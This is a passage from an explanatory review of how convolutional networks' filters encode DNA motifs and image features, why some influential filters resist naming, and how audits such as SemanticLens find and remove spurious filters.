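Sequencing machines write N when they cannot identify a letter, and programs add Ns to the end of short reads to make them all the same length. The network receives each N as a column of four zeros. One of its 512 first-layer filters had almost only negative weights and a positive bias, which is a constant added to the filter's sum, so it responds only to missing letters. For example, if the bias is 0.6 and each known letter contributes −0.1, the sum for 15 known letters is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, which the network sets to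 zero. For 15 Ns, the sum is 0.6.

The standard procedure would not have revealed this, because it counts only A, C, G and T. The filter's motif is therefore almost blank, and the filter could be mistaken for one that measures base composition. Bartoszewicz and colleagues noticed what the filter was doing when they calculated contributions relative to a read made entirely of Ns. Compared with that baseline, the filter's lack of response to real DNA counts as a change, and the filter made a positive contribution at every position in over 99.9% of the reads.

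This figure depends heavily on the baseline. With an ordinary read as the baseline, the filter would have contributed nothing to most reads, because its output is zero for both the baseline and those reads. Because its output is the same for nearly every read, the filter also cannot distinguish the two kinds of virus by itself. Its contributions did differ between the two classes, and Bartoszewicz and colleagues speculate that this is because the genomes of viruses that don't infect humans were of lower quality. But for reads without missing letters, the difference must come from the way later layers combine this filter with others.

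Training may also have encouraged such a filter, since it replaced a quarter of the letters with Ns at random. One could test whether the network relies on the filter by switching it off and comparing the effect on complete reads with the effect on reads that contain Ns.

Bartoszewicz and colleagues also found that some letters appear regularly in a filter's motif even though their weights lower the filter's response. They appear because they often occur alongside letters that activate the filter. A motif can therefore match a catalogue entry partly through letters that do not activate the filter.

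### Whole motifs or fragments

Whether a first-layer filter learns a whole motif depends largely on the design of the network. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, illustrate this with two filters, one for CAC and one for GTG. Both fragments occur in the sites CACGTG and GTGCAC, but in opposite orders. If the network pools each filter's output over three positions, the next layer can still detect which fragment came first. If it pools over twenty, it loses the order and can distinguish the sites only if its first-layer filters cover more of each site.

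To test this, Koo and Eddy implanted the motifs of 12 proteins in random DNA sequences and trained CNNs to predict which motifs each sequence contained. Each network had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters wide.

| Positions pooled after the first layer | Average score | Filters that match any motif in JASPAR | Filters that match an implanted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24% | 1% |
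| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 99% | 97% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

The network without pooling was about as accurate as the best one, although hardly any of its first-layer filters matched an implanted motif. It assembled the motifs in its second layer, where 85% of the filters matched one. A network can therefore contain recognisable detectors even when its first-layer filters are unrecognisable.

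The same pattern appeared with real DNA and the same 12 proteins. Without pooling, 2% of the filters matched a relevant motif, and with pooling over 25 positions, 75% did. The network with pooling scored slightly lower (0.903 versus 0.918), but increasing its first-layer filters from 30 to 120 raised its score to 0.920.

Pei and colleagues copied Basset's settings and pooled over three positions, which is in the range where Koo and Eddy found that filters mostly learned fragments of motifs. Many of the unmatched filters in such networks are therefore more likely to be fragments than undiscovered motifs. The twelve overlapping CTCF filters also fit this explanation. Their number is not good evidence that CTCF is important, because Koo and Eddy found that the number of filters per motif varied even when all motifs were equally common.

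Koo and Eddy's results also cast doubt on the matches. Without pooling, nearly a quarter of the filters matched something in JASPAR, but almost none of those matches were relevant to the task. Their threshold would allow about one chance match for every ten filters, so chance explains only part of this. The rest may come from fragments that happen to resemble another protein's motif. Basset's 45% match rate therefore doesn't measure how many filters detect a relevant binding site, and the evidence from particular tissues is more convincing.

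### Designing filters that people can read

Like wide pooling, an exponential activation function can help filters learn whole motifs. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) used one to turn each first-layer filter's sum into its activation. Most networks keep positive sums as they are, so a sum of 4 gives an activation four times as large as a sum of 1. With an exponential function, the activation is about twenty times as large. The function also amplifies weak, accidental responses, so the network has to learn filters that respond to little besides the real motif. In a deep network trained on real DNA, this raised the share of filters matching a relevant motif from about 1% to 58%.

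*ExplaiNN* (2023) uses the exponential function and gives each filter its own small network, which produces a single number. The final layer is a weighted sum of these numbers, so each filter's contribution to the output can be calculated exactly, as it can for a filter in the last layer of an average-pooled image network. But a plain sum cannot represent a rule such as "these two proteins bind only when their sites are close together".

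Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) allow for such rules in *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics*. Training penalises their network, ARGMINN, whenever two filters respond to the same letters, which pushes it towards one motif per filter. Later layers then learn how the motifs combine. In their tests, ARGMINN generally missed the fewest relevant motifs and learned the fewest duplicates. On data for the protein FOXA2, four of its filters most closely matched a relevant motif, compared with two in an ordinary CNN.

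Many researchers no longer interpret single filters. Instead, they calculate how much each letter of the input contributes to the prediction, then use a program called TF-MoDISco to group the important stretches into motifs. This takes all layers into account, so it can recover a motif that is spread over several filters, as features in image networks can be too. But it does not show what any one filter encodes. Tseng and colleagues also found that TF-MoDISco produced many duplicates and many patterns that matched no relevant motif.

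TF-MoDISco and the conversion of filters into motifs both remain in use, and *DeepGeSeq* (Li, 2026) presents a software package that offers both. In one test, Li inserted the motifs of four proteins into random DNA and trained a CNN with 20 filters and wide pooling. The filters that had learned a protein's motif contributed most to the prediction for that protein. This directly links a filter's influence to the motif it encodes, but the conditions were ideal, because the network was designed to capture whole motifs and the data contained no other signal.

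The results on real data are harder to interpret. Li trained a Basset-style network with 600 first-layer filters on data from mouse cells. All 600 filters matched a motif in CIS-BP, but only 320 matched one in JASPAR. Li accepted matches with a P value below 0.05. If that threshold applies to each comparison, a random filter would match about 50 motifs in a catalogue of 1,000. Repeating the search with filters from an untrained network would show how many of the 600 matches to expect by chance.

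## Why would a network rely on filters that people cannot name?

Studies of networks trained on photographs, mammograms and DNA all found some influential filters that people could not name or match to a known pattern. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these filters, and more than one may apply to the same network.

### Patterns too faint for people to see

Nothing in a network's training favours the cues that people use. If a faint pattern in the pixels predicts "cat", training will give weight to it, just as it would to whiskers.

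Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define such patterns precisely for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature, so the pooled activation of a last-layer filter counts as one. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

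average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary has made the most harmful change δ to each image, out of a set of changes that are usually too small to notice:

average of [lowest possible y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, suppose that cat pictures contain a fine checkerboard pattern that shifts each pixel by half a step on the 255-step brightness scale, and that dog pictures contain the reverse pattern. A filter that adds up the shifts over 1,000 pixels, counting those that match the cat pattern as positive and those that oppose it as negative, gets +500 for cats and −500 for dogs, so it separates the classes well. An adversary who moves every pixel of a cat picture by one step against the pattern changes the total from +500 to −500. A person would not notice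 the pattern or the change.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. For example, they altered a training picture of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

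| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs visibly look like will call real dogs cats. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 43.7% is more than four times the accuracy of random guessing, and the network can only have reached it by learning from the alterations. In the version with random classes, the alterations might have added slight visible features of the labelled class to each picture, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a check that found a small amount of such leakage. In the fixed version, the visible features point to the wrong answer, so they could only have lowered the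 score.

The faint patterns also seem to be present in the photographs themselves and not just specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures, as one would expect if the networks had learned similar patterns.

The work by Ilyas and colleagues is strong evidence that patterns invisible to people can be enough to classify photographs. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because it doesn't measure how much of their score comes from such patterns when visible cues are available and correct. The researchers also did not trace the patterns to particular filters.

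Later papers dispute what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small but highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a filter that looks meaningless may be detecting part of something familiar. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

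Some adversarial examples may involve no useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such cases exist. How easily an attacker can fool a network therefore does not measure how much the network relies on invisible patterns.

### Patterns that are easy to compute

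A network may also rely on some predictive cues more than others because they take less computation. The best-known example is the claim that CNNs recognise objects by their texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, whereas people mostly label such pictures by shape. The same type of network learned to use shape when trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so its design did not force it to use texture.

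Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in this test. The "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so the texture's class took up more of the picture. And the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose shape. A more basic problem is that a forced choice between two cues shows which one a network follows when they conflict, but not how much it relies on either in an ordinary photograph.

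Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time. They used 800 photographs from 16 broad categories and showed them to 20 people for a fifth of a second each. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the overall outline but leaves many parts whole. A six-by-six grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

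| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP (a transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

(Each figure is the share of the original accuracy that remained.)

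The ResNet-50 with basic training lost by far the most accuracy when the shuffling broke up parts of objects. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture.

The comparison between the columns is not quite fair, though. The researchers' own measurements show that smoothing left about half of the texture in place, whereas the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger reduction in texture might have done more damage. The comparison between people and networks is fairer, since both saw the same pictures. Losing either cue affected the older ResNet-50 more than it affected people. Because this was true of smoothing too, the original claim was not wholly mistaken, but the network differed most from people when local shape was disrupted.

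Relying on local shape could produce filters that are hard to name. People have words for ears and wheels, but few for the contour where an ear meets a head. Many influential filters in the AlexNet study responded to such pieces, including the bottom of a bicycle wheel. The difference between the two ResNet-50s shows that this preference depends on training, although EfficientNet's result shows that a newer CNN is not necessarily closer to people.

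What counts as an easy cue also depends on the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical and five satellite or aerial collections. The networks trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, and those trained on satellite or aerial images more on texture. These cues may be appropriate, since pathologists use the colour of stained tissue, and a field of crops has a texture but no characteristic outline.

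Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured directly how hard a feature is to compute. They re-expressed the last-layer activations of a ResNet-50 as 10,000 features, each a combination of filters. For each feature, they tested how well a simple linear formula could predict it from the activations at each earlier stage of the network:

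complexity = 1 − (average accuracy of the prediction over all stages)

Suppose a network has four stages. If the accuracies for a feature are 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, its complexity is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, because the feature is available almost from the start. If they are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, its complexity is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, because the network needs most of its stages to compute it.

The simplest features included detectors of grass, sky, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks, while the most complex included detectors of ears, whiskers and insects' legs. Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by the average size of its contribution to the class score. After one pass through the training data, complexity and importance had no clear relationship. After 90 passes, the important features were mostly simple ones. The top 1% by importance had also become simpler during training, so the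 network now computed its most important features in earlier layers.

Frequency may partly explain this. A feature that appears in many pictures gets a higher average contribution, and grass appears in more pictures than whiskers do. Removing many of the complex features together noticeably reduced accuracy, so they also matter more than their individual scores suggest.

These results explain spurious filters better than unnameable ones. A network can easily detect grass and watermarks, but people can name them just as easily. A preference for simple cues can therefore explain why an influential filter does not match what an expert would use. It explains a filter that people cannot name only when the simple cue is something like a fragment of contour.

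### Concepts that do not line up with filters

The network may be using perfectly ordinary concepts that no single filter represents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two filters both respond to wheels and to fur, but in different proportions:

| The picture shows | Filter A | Filter B | 3A − 2B | 3B − 2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a wheel | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| fur | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
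| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither filter seems to detect a single recognisable feature. The pictures that activate A most contain both wheels and fur. The next strongest are a mix of wheel pictures and fur pictures, because a large patch of fur activates A more than a small wheel does. Yet the combination 3A − 2B detects wheels perfectly and ignores fur.

Suppose filter A responds to a wheel with a value of 3 and to fur with 2, while filter B responds to a wheel with 2 and to fur with 3. The network's weights for "bicycle" are 3 for A and −2 for B. For a picture of a wheel, A contributes 9 to the bicycle score and B contributes −4. For a picture of fur, A contributes 6 and B contributes −6, so the fur has no effect. The score therefore depends only on wheels, but anyone who inspects A, the top contributor, will find an unintelligible mixture of wheels and fur. The network is using a feature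 that people recognise, which it computes by combining filters that do not match that feature individually.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested how often real concepts involve several filters. They used an AlexNet and a collection of more than 60,000 pictures with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts. For each concept, they found the single filter that best outlined it in the pictures. They also trained a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer to do the same job:

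predicted outline = positions where σ(Σ w_k × [1 if filter k is strongly active, otherwise 0]) > ½

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of the concepts, compared with 92% in the first layer. When the task was only to tell whether a picture contained the concept, the figures for the five layers were between 85% and 90%.

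A combination of filters should outline a concept at least as well as the best single filter, because it can always copy that filter by giving the others a weight of zero. When a combination did worse, the cause was usually a shortage of examples or very small objects. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than the fact that combinations usually did better. In networks trained on labelled photographs, combinations scored about two to four times as high as single filters. In networks trained without labels, they scored five to six times as high.

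Combining eight of the last layer's 256 filters was enough for the best results at outlining parts of objects, and combining 16 was enough for whole objects. For about 80% of concepts in the later layers, the filters that matched a concept well on their own also tended to get large weights in the combination. A short list of top filters may therefore contain parts of the concept, even if no single filter encodes all of it.

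A combination of filters can outline dogs well even if the network does not use the information in that form. Other attempts to read information from a layer have the same limitation.

The mixing can have two causes. One is that the concepts lie at an angle to the filters, as in the wheel and fur example, even though there are as many filters as concepts. The other is that a layer has to represent more concepts than it has filters, which makes some mixing unavoidable. Researchers call this superposition. It does little harm if the concepts that share a filter, such as a beak and a car's wing mirror, seldom appear in the same picture.

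A filter that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found one in a ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To detect such filters automatically, they looked for filters that contributed to more than one class. For each class, they calculated which filters in the previous layer had caused the response. If a filter detects one thing that two classes share, such as fur in two breeds of dog, the causes should be similar. For the clock and cauliflower filter, the similarity between the causes was 0.47, below the limit of 0.5 they had set, on a scale where 1 means the same proportions.

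They then split the filter. Its inputs fall into three groups: those that matter mainly for clocks (P), those that matter mainly for cauliflowers (Q), and the rest (R). The first new filter keeps P and R, and the second keeps Q and R. That counts R twice, so a third filter containing only R is subtracted:

(P + R) + (Q + R) − R = P + Q + R

The sum is the same as before, so the network's answers do not change. Across all the polysemantic filters found in the layer, the first new filter had 114% of the original activation on pictures of its own concept and −9% on pictures of the other concept. The second had 125% and −21%, respectively.

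This is good evidence that at least some muddled filters are two clear detectors that share an output. But it covers only the filters the method is designed to find, whose concepts belong to different classes and depend on different inputs. Hesse and colleagues show the clock and cauliflower example, but they did not ask people whether the new filters were easier to name. Low similarity could also arise if a network detects the same thing differently in two classes.

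### Filters that correct other filters

In the wheel and fur example, filter B corrects the bicycle score by cancelling filter A's response to fur. Someone who looks for a bicycle part in B will not find one, but the score would be wrong without it.

Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, describe a similar division of labour between filters in networks that identify birds. One filter may respond to both blue and black heads, and another only to blue heads. If both filters are active, the head is probably blue, and if only the first is active, it is probably black. Guo and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not measure how common it is.

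Other filters lower a class's score because their pattern is evidence for a rival class. Fel and colleagues found that numerous features in their ResNet-50 were important because they reduced a class's score, and that most of these were simple. Such filters can still be easy to name. For example, people could recognise what the wing filter that counts against "boat" detects, but only if they looked at pictures of aeroplanes.

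A filter might also keep the network's answer stable when the image is noisy. The most suggestive example comes from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026). They looked for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that can stand in for the whole network on a given task. One of their networks was a small ResNet with 72 filters, trained on CIFAR-10. They started with all 72 and went through them one by one, removing a filter if the score for the correct class stayed within 2 points of the full network's score without it.

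They ran this procedure with two different checks. The usual check measures the score on a few sample pictures. The stricter check has a program prove that the score stays within the limit for every small alteration of those pictures. The usual check left circuits of 16.5 filters on average, and only 46.5% of them met the stricter standard. The circuits found with proofs had 19.2 filters on average, and all of them met it.

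Hadad and colleagues then examined two circuits for a picture of a bird with added noise, most of it below the bird. The circuits shared three first-layer filters, which all responded to the bird's outline but had negative or near-zero values in the noisy area. The circuit found with proofs also had a fourth, which gave a strong positive response only in that area. This filter doesn't match any feature people would recognise in a bird, but Hadad and colleagues suggest that it may help to stabilise the signal in the noisy area.

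This example covers only one filter and one picture, and the researchers present it as an illustration. There is some causal evidence, because the procedure kept the filter after failing to prove that the circuit would stay within the limit without it. But the result depends on the order in which the procedure tries the filters, so a different order might have kept another one. The published maps also show the filter's response only to the noisy picture. If it responds the same way to the clean picture, as it might, then it detects something about the ground below the bird rather than the noise. Comparing the two responses would show which it detects.

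### Patterns that nobody has named yet

Sometimes people recognise the feature a filter encodes but have no word for it. Fong and Vedaldi found a filter in their AlexNet that was among the best at outlining sheep, cows and horses. None of these names fits, because each covers only some of what activates the filter. When Fong and Vedaldi looked at the pictures together, they saw that the filter responds to the torsos of grazing animals. The AlexNet filter for wheels, legs and paws may be similar.

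A feature may also have a name that is missing from the annotators' list. Fel and colleagues found detectors of blurred backgrounds and low-resolution pictures. A photographer would recognise these features at once, but they match nothing on a list of objects, parts, materials and colours.

In science, a filter that people cannot name could encode a feature that specialists have overlooked, such as the impala's black spots or, less certainly, a DNA motif that is not in the catalogues.

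The weakness of this explanation is that it could apply to any filter people fail to name, since an eleventh expert might name a pattern that ten others could not. A new name should therefore be tested like any other description, by whether it predicts the filter's activations on new pictures.

### Would better labels or better units remove the mismatch?

The explanations lead to different expectations about which remedies would work.

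| If the cause is | Better labels | Better units |
|---|---|---|
| patterns too faint to see | would not help | would not help |
| a preference for easy cues | would expose the mismatch but not remove it | would expose the mismatch but not remove it |
| concepts that do not line up with filters | would help little | would remove it |
| filters that correct other filters | would help if they described the filter's job | would help in some cases |
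| missing names | would remove it | would help little |

Treating 3A − 2B as a single unit would remove the need to explain filter B's correcting role separately, because the combination includes the correction and can be called a wheel detector. A filter that stabilises the answer under noise would still need to be described by what it does for the network rather than by what it looks like.

Ilyas and colleagues take the most pessimistic view, that an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on non-robust features, so the training has to change. This may be slightly too strong. Researchers could amplify a faint pattern until people could see it, and people could then name a regular one, such as a checkerboard. But they still could not see the pattern in an ordinary photograph, so they could not check the basis for the network's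 output by looking at the picture.

The evidence so far suggests that better units of analysis help people name what a network uses, but do not make the network rely on relevant features. Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features that people could locate, but one of the most active features that Nakka extracted from a mammogram network responded to the background.

Researchers could estimate how much each cause matters by applying the remedies in turn to the same network. They would first separate the influential filters that people cannot name into better units and ask people to name those. Specialists could then examine the units that still had no name, using amplified images and describing what they saw in their own words. The share of the network's score that remained unexplained after both steps would be an upper limit on the share that comes from patterns people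 cannot recognise at all.

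## Can a mismatch be found and corrected?

Correcting a network starts with finding the filters that respond to the wrong things. Singla and Feizi paid crowd workers to label five filters per class. Labelling every filter in a large network this way would be too expensive. In 2025, Dreyer and colleagues automated the labelling with SemanticLens, which uses a vision-language model in place of crowd workers.

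### How SemanticLens audits a network

For each filter, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the images that activate the filter most (30 for ImageNet), and crop each one to the region responsible.
2. Use a vision-language model such as CLIP to convert each crop into a vector, a long list of numbers, and average the vectors. These models give similar vectors to images and texts with similar meanings, so the average represents what the crops have in common.
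3. Write one list of valid concepts for the class and one of spurious concepts, and convert these texts into vectors too.
4. Compare the filter's vector with each list.
5. Calculate the filter's relevance to the class score by passing relevance back through the network.

The comparison in step 4 gives each filter two scores. The first is

valid score = highest value of [similarity to a valid concept − similarity to an empty text]

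and the spurious score is the same with the other list. Subtracting the similarity to an empty text removes whatever resemblance the crops have to any text at all. With invented numbers, a filter in the audit of "ox" might have a similarity of 0.21 to "curved horns", 0.27 to "palm tree" and 0.23 to the empty text. If these are the best matches on the two lists, its valid score is −0.02 and its spurious score is 0.04, so it counts as spurious.

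Ideally, every relevant filter would have a positive valid score and a negative spurious score. If both scores are negative, the filter encodes something on neither the valid nor the spurious list, and a person has to look at it. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues found three such filters that were relevant to the class "ox". They responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which occur in ImageNet's pictures of oxen.

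### The ImageNet audit

When the researchers added these three concepts to the spurious list and audited the layer, they found filters for palm trees, Indian people and carts among those relevant to "ox", alongside filters for fur and curved horns. To check whether the cues affect the output, they generated pictures that showed the cues but no ox. A real picture of an ox got a higher "ox" score than a generated one more than 98% of the time when the generated pictures showed only one cue. When the generated pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them.

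These cues seldom seem to be enough by themselves, since a class can rank in the top five out of a thousand without being the network's answer. A comparison with a VGG-16 is better evidence that the audit works. The audit had found palm-tree filters among the relevant ones in the ResNet-50 but not in the VGG-16, and adding palm trees to the generated pictures affected the ResNet-50 much more than the VGG-16.

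Dreyer and colleagues then audited the ResNet-50 on 26 more classes, from "red fox" to "screwdriver". In every class, some of the relevant filters matched no valid concept. The network used snow as evidence for "shovel", children for "screwdriver" and Black people for "steel drum".

This result sounds worse than it is, because the audit measured a filter's relevance by its highest value on any test picture of the class. A snow filter that matters in one picture of a shovel therefore counts as relevant even if it contributes nothing to the others. The lists of valid concepts are also uneven. The list for "red fox" includes "running through snow" and the list for "pier" includes "open water view", so a filter for snow or water could pass as valid, while a filter for a real feature of foxes that nobody listed would fail. The audit is a good way to choose filters for closer inspection, but the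 share that pass depends heavily on who wrote the lists.

The wider and more accurate CNNs in the study had better valid scores, while many of VGG-16's filters matched neither list. This trend may not hold for vision models in general, because a much larger comparison by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that more accurate models tend to have less interpretable units.

### Melanoma and the ABCDE rule

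Dermatologists look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving (change over time). An audit can use this rule as a list of valid concepts, which experts wrote for their own use. Dreyer and colleagues used it to audit a VGG-16 that sorts close-up photographs of skin into "melanoma" and "other". Their valid concepts included "ragged border" for B, "blue-white veil" for C and "crusty surface" for E. The spurious ones included hairs, rulers, plasters and reddened skin.

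The network had learned several signs dermatologists use, such as the blue-white veil and irregular streaks for melanoma and a regular border for harmless spots. But filters for red skin and blue plasters also contributed strongly to "other", and one for a measuring scale contributed slightly more to "melanoma" than to "other". The researchers labelled 40 of the 512 filters in the last layer as spurious.

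An audit of this kind cannot cover the whole ABCDE rule. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, two dermatologists graded 100 similar images only for asymmetry, border and colour. They left out diameter because most of the images had no scale, and a single image cannot show how a spot has changed. Without a scale, a filter that matches "large lesion" may respond to how much of the frame the lesion fills, which depends on the camera as well as the lesion. A ruler provides that scale, so it has some relevance to a dermatologist, although nothing suggests that this network used it to measure anything.

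### What the embedding model knows

SemanticLens can recognise only what its vision-language model recognises. For the skin images, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. A general model might identify plasters well but irregular pigment networks badly, and the audit would then find the artefacts but miss the medical signs.

They also tested how well the labels fit. For each possible label, they generated 40 pictures and measured how strongly each filter responded to them. A label scores close to 1 if the filter responds to its pictures about as strongly as to those of the best label on the list. Averaged over five CNNs and three lists, SemanticLens scored 0.54, 0.52 and 0.49 with three versions of CLIP. The choice of list mattered more than the version of CLIP. For the ResNet-50, the score was 0.75 when the labels were ImageNet's class names and 0.45 when they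 were 1,344 objects, parts, colours and textures. Random labels scored below 0.1 on both lists, so the method works, but many filters have a better label on the list than the one it assigns.

Like many other labelling methods, SemanticLens uses only the images that activate a filter most, so it can miss what activates the filter moderately.

### Removing the offending filters

The correction that takes the least work is to switch off the filters that the audit has labelled as spurious. Dreyer and colleagues did this with the 40 filters in the melanoma network, without retraining it. They also tried retraining the network after removing pictures with artefacts from the training data and overlaying handmade artefacts on a random selection of the remaining pictures. Both corrections improved accuracy on test pictures without artefacts, especially on melanomas, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

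Removing the 40 filters also achieved little. When the researchers pasted rulers and plasters onto clean test pictures or tinted the pictures red, the network without those filters was only slightly less sensitive to the changes than the original. With the red tint, its accuracy on the "other" class still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to all three artefacts.

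However, the red tint is a doubtful test of the red-skin filters. According to the audit, the network treated red skin as evidence for "other", so more of it should have helped the network recognise these cases. The tint also covers the lesion, whose colour is legitimate evidence, and this may explain much of the drop. The rulers and plasters are less open to this objection, but the comparison still favours the retrained network because it had learned from pictures with similar overlays.

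Removal can work better when researchers choose filters by their effect on errors rather than by their appearance. For example, Ghorbani and Zou repaired a face classifier by removing filters chosen by Shapley value, without having to identify what those filters detected.

In *Explaining Failure* (2020), Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues looked for the filters behind individual mistakes. For each class, they recorded how much every filter in a network's last convolutional layer contributed to the class score (activation times gradient) across the training pictures. When the network misclassified a new picture, they called a filter "surprised" if its contribution was above the 99.9th percentile for the correct class. In a VGG16 that mistook a goldfish for a roundworm, the training pictures that most activated one such filter showed wheels.

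They left the filter in place and blanked out the parts of the picture that activated it, in this case one of the fish, and the network then recognised the goldfish. This approach corrected 5,116 of VGG16's mistakes on ImageNet's validation pictures, about 36%. But that total counts a picture as corrected if any of 44 combinations of settings worked. The best single combination corrected 1,459 pictures, about 10%. Blanking out regions without singling out a filter corrected at most 1,180, so identifying the filter helped only a little. The method also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it can help diagnose mistakes but can't fix them in a network in use.

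Sometimes the problem is a filter that responds too little. VGG16 failed to recognise a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, on red ground. The filter with the largest shortfall normally responded to pale ground around the animal. When Hartley and colleagues recoloured the ground white in a photo editor, the network gave the right answer. This is only one picture, but it is direct evidence that the background affected the answer. Switching the filter off would not have helped, because its contribution was already too low.

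Abdiyeva, Lukac and Ahuja (2021), in *Remove to Improve*, asked when removing filters makes a network more accurate. They found that accuracy rises for classes that use similar filters to related classes but are not too crowded together with them. This gain doesn't show that the removed filters were spurious. If a network loses a filter that distinguishes wolves from huskies and starts labelling both "husky", it will recognise more huskies but fewer wolves.

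Indiscriminate removal can also make a network harder to understand. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) examined the concepts a network used to recognise parachutes after different amounts of pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. With 10% removed, the main concept was more centred on the parachute itself. By 50%, some lesser concepts mixed in vehicles, people and beaches, and by 70% the concepts were much less distinct.

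### Why removal can fail

Several filters may respond to the same cue. Suppose a ruler raises the "melanoma" score by 3.0 through ten filters that add 0.3 each. If an audit identifies four of them and an engineer switches those off, the ruler still adds 1.8. The audit may miss the other six because they respond to rulers only moderately, so rulers never appear among their top images. This would explain why the melanoma network stayed sensitive to rulers after losing 40 filters, although Dreyer and colleagues did not trace the remaining sensitivity to particular filters.

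Removing a polysemantic filter has the opposite problem, because it also removes useful evidence. If one filter responds to both rulers and ragged borders, switching it off makes the network less sensitive to rulers but worse at recognising melanomas. An engineer could in principle split such a filter by its inputs, as Hesse and colleagues did with their filter for clocks and cauliflowers, and remove only the unwanted half.

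Two methods remove less than a whole filter, but they can still disrupt other things the network recognises. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) treats the spurious feature as a separate class. It trains a copy of the network to recognise that class, finds the connection responsible, and edits the same connection in the original. According to the paper, this connection may also help with other classifications. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) addresses methods that suppress a combination of filters. If the combination for a timestamp overlaps with those for other concepts, suppressing it damages them too. The paper adjusts the combinations to reduce this overlap, and in a VGG16 the adjusted combination located the timestamp more precisely.

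Another reason is that the fault may extend beyond the layer the engineer edits. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separates two effects of learning a shortcut, encoding the spurious feature and losing information about the core one, and finds that neither is confined to a single layer. Earlier layers contributed more to encoding the spurious feature, and later ones to losing the core feature. Removing a plaster filter from the last layer cannot restore information about the lesion's border that the network has already lost.

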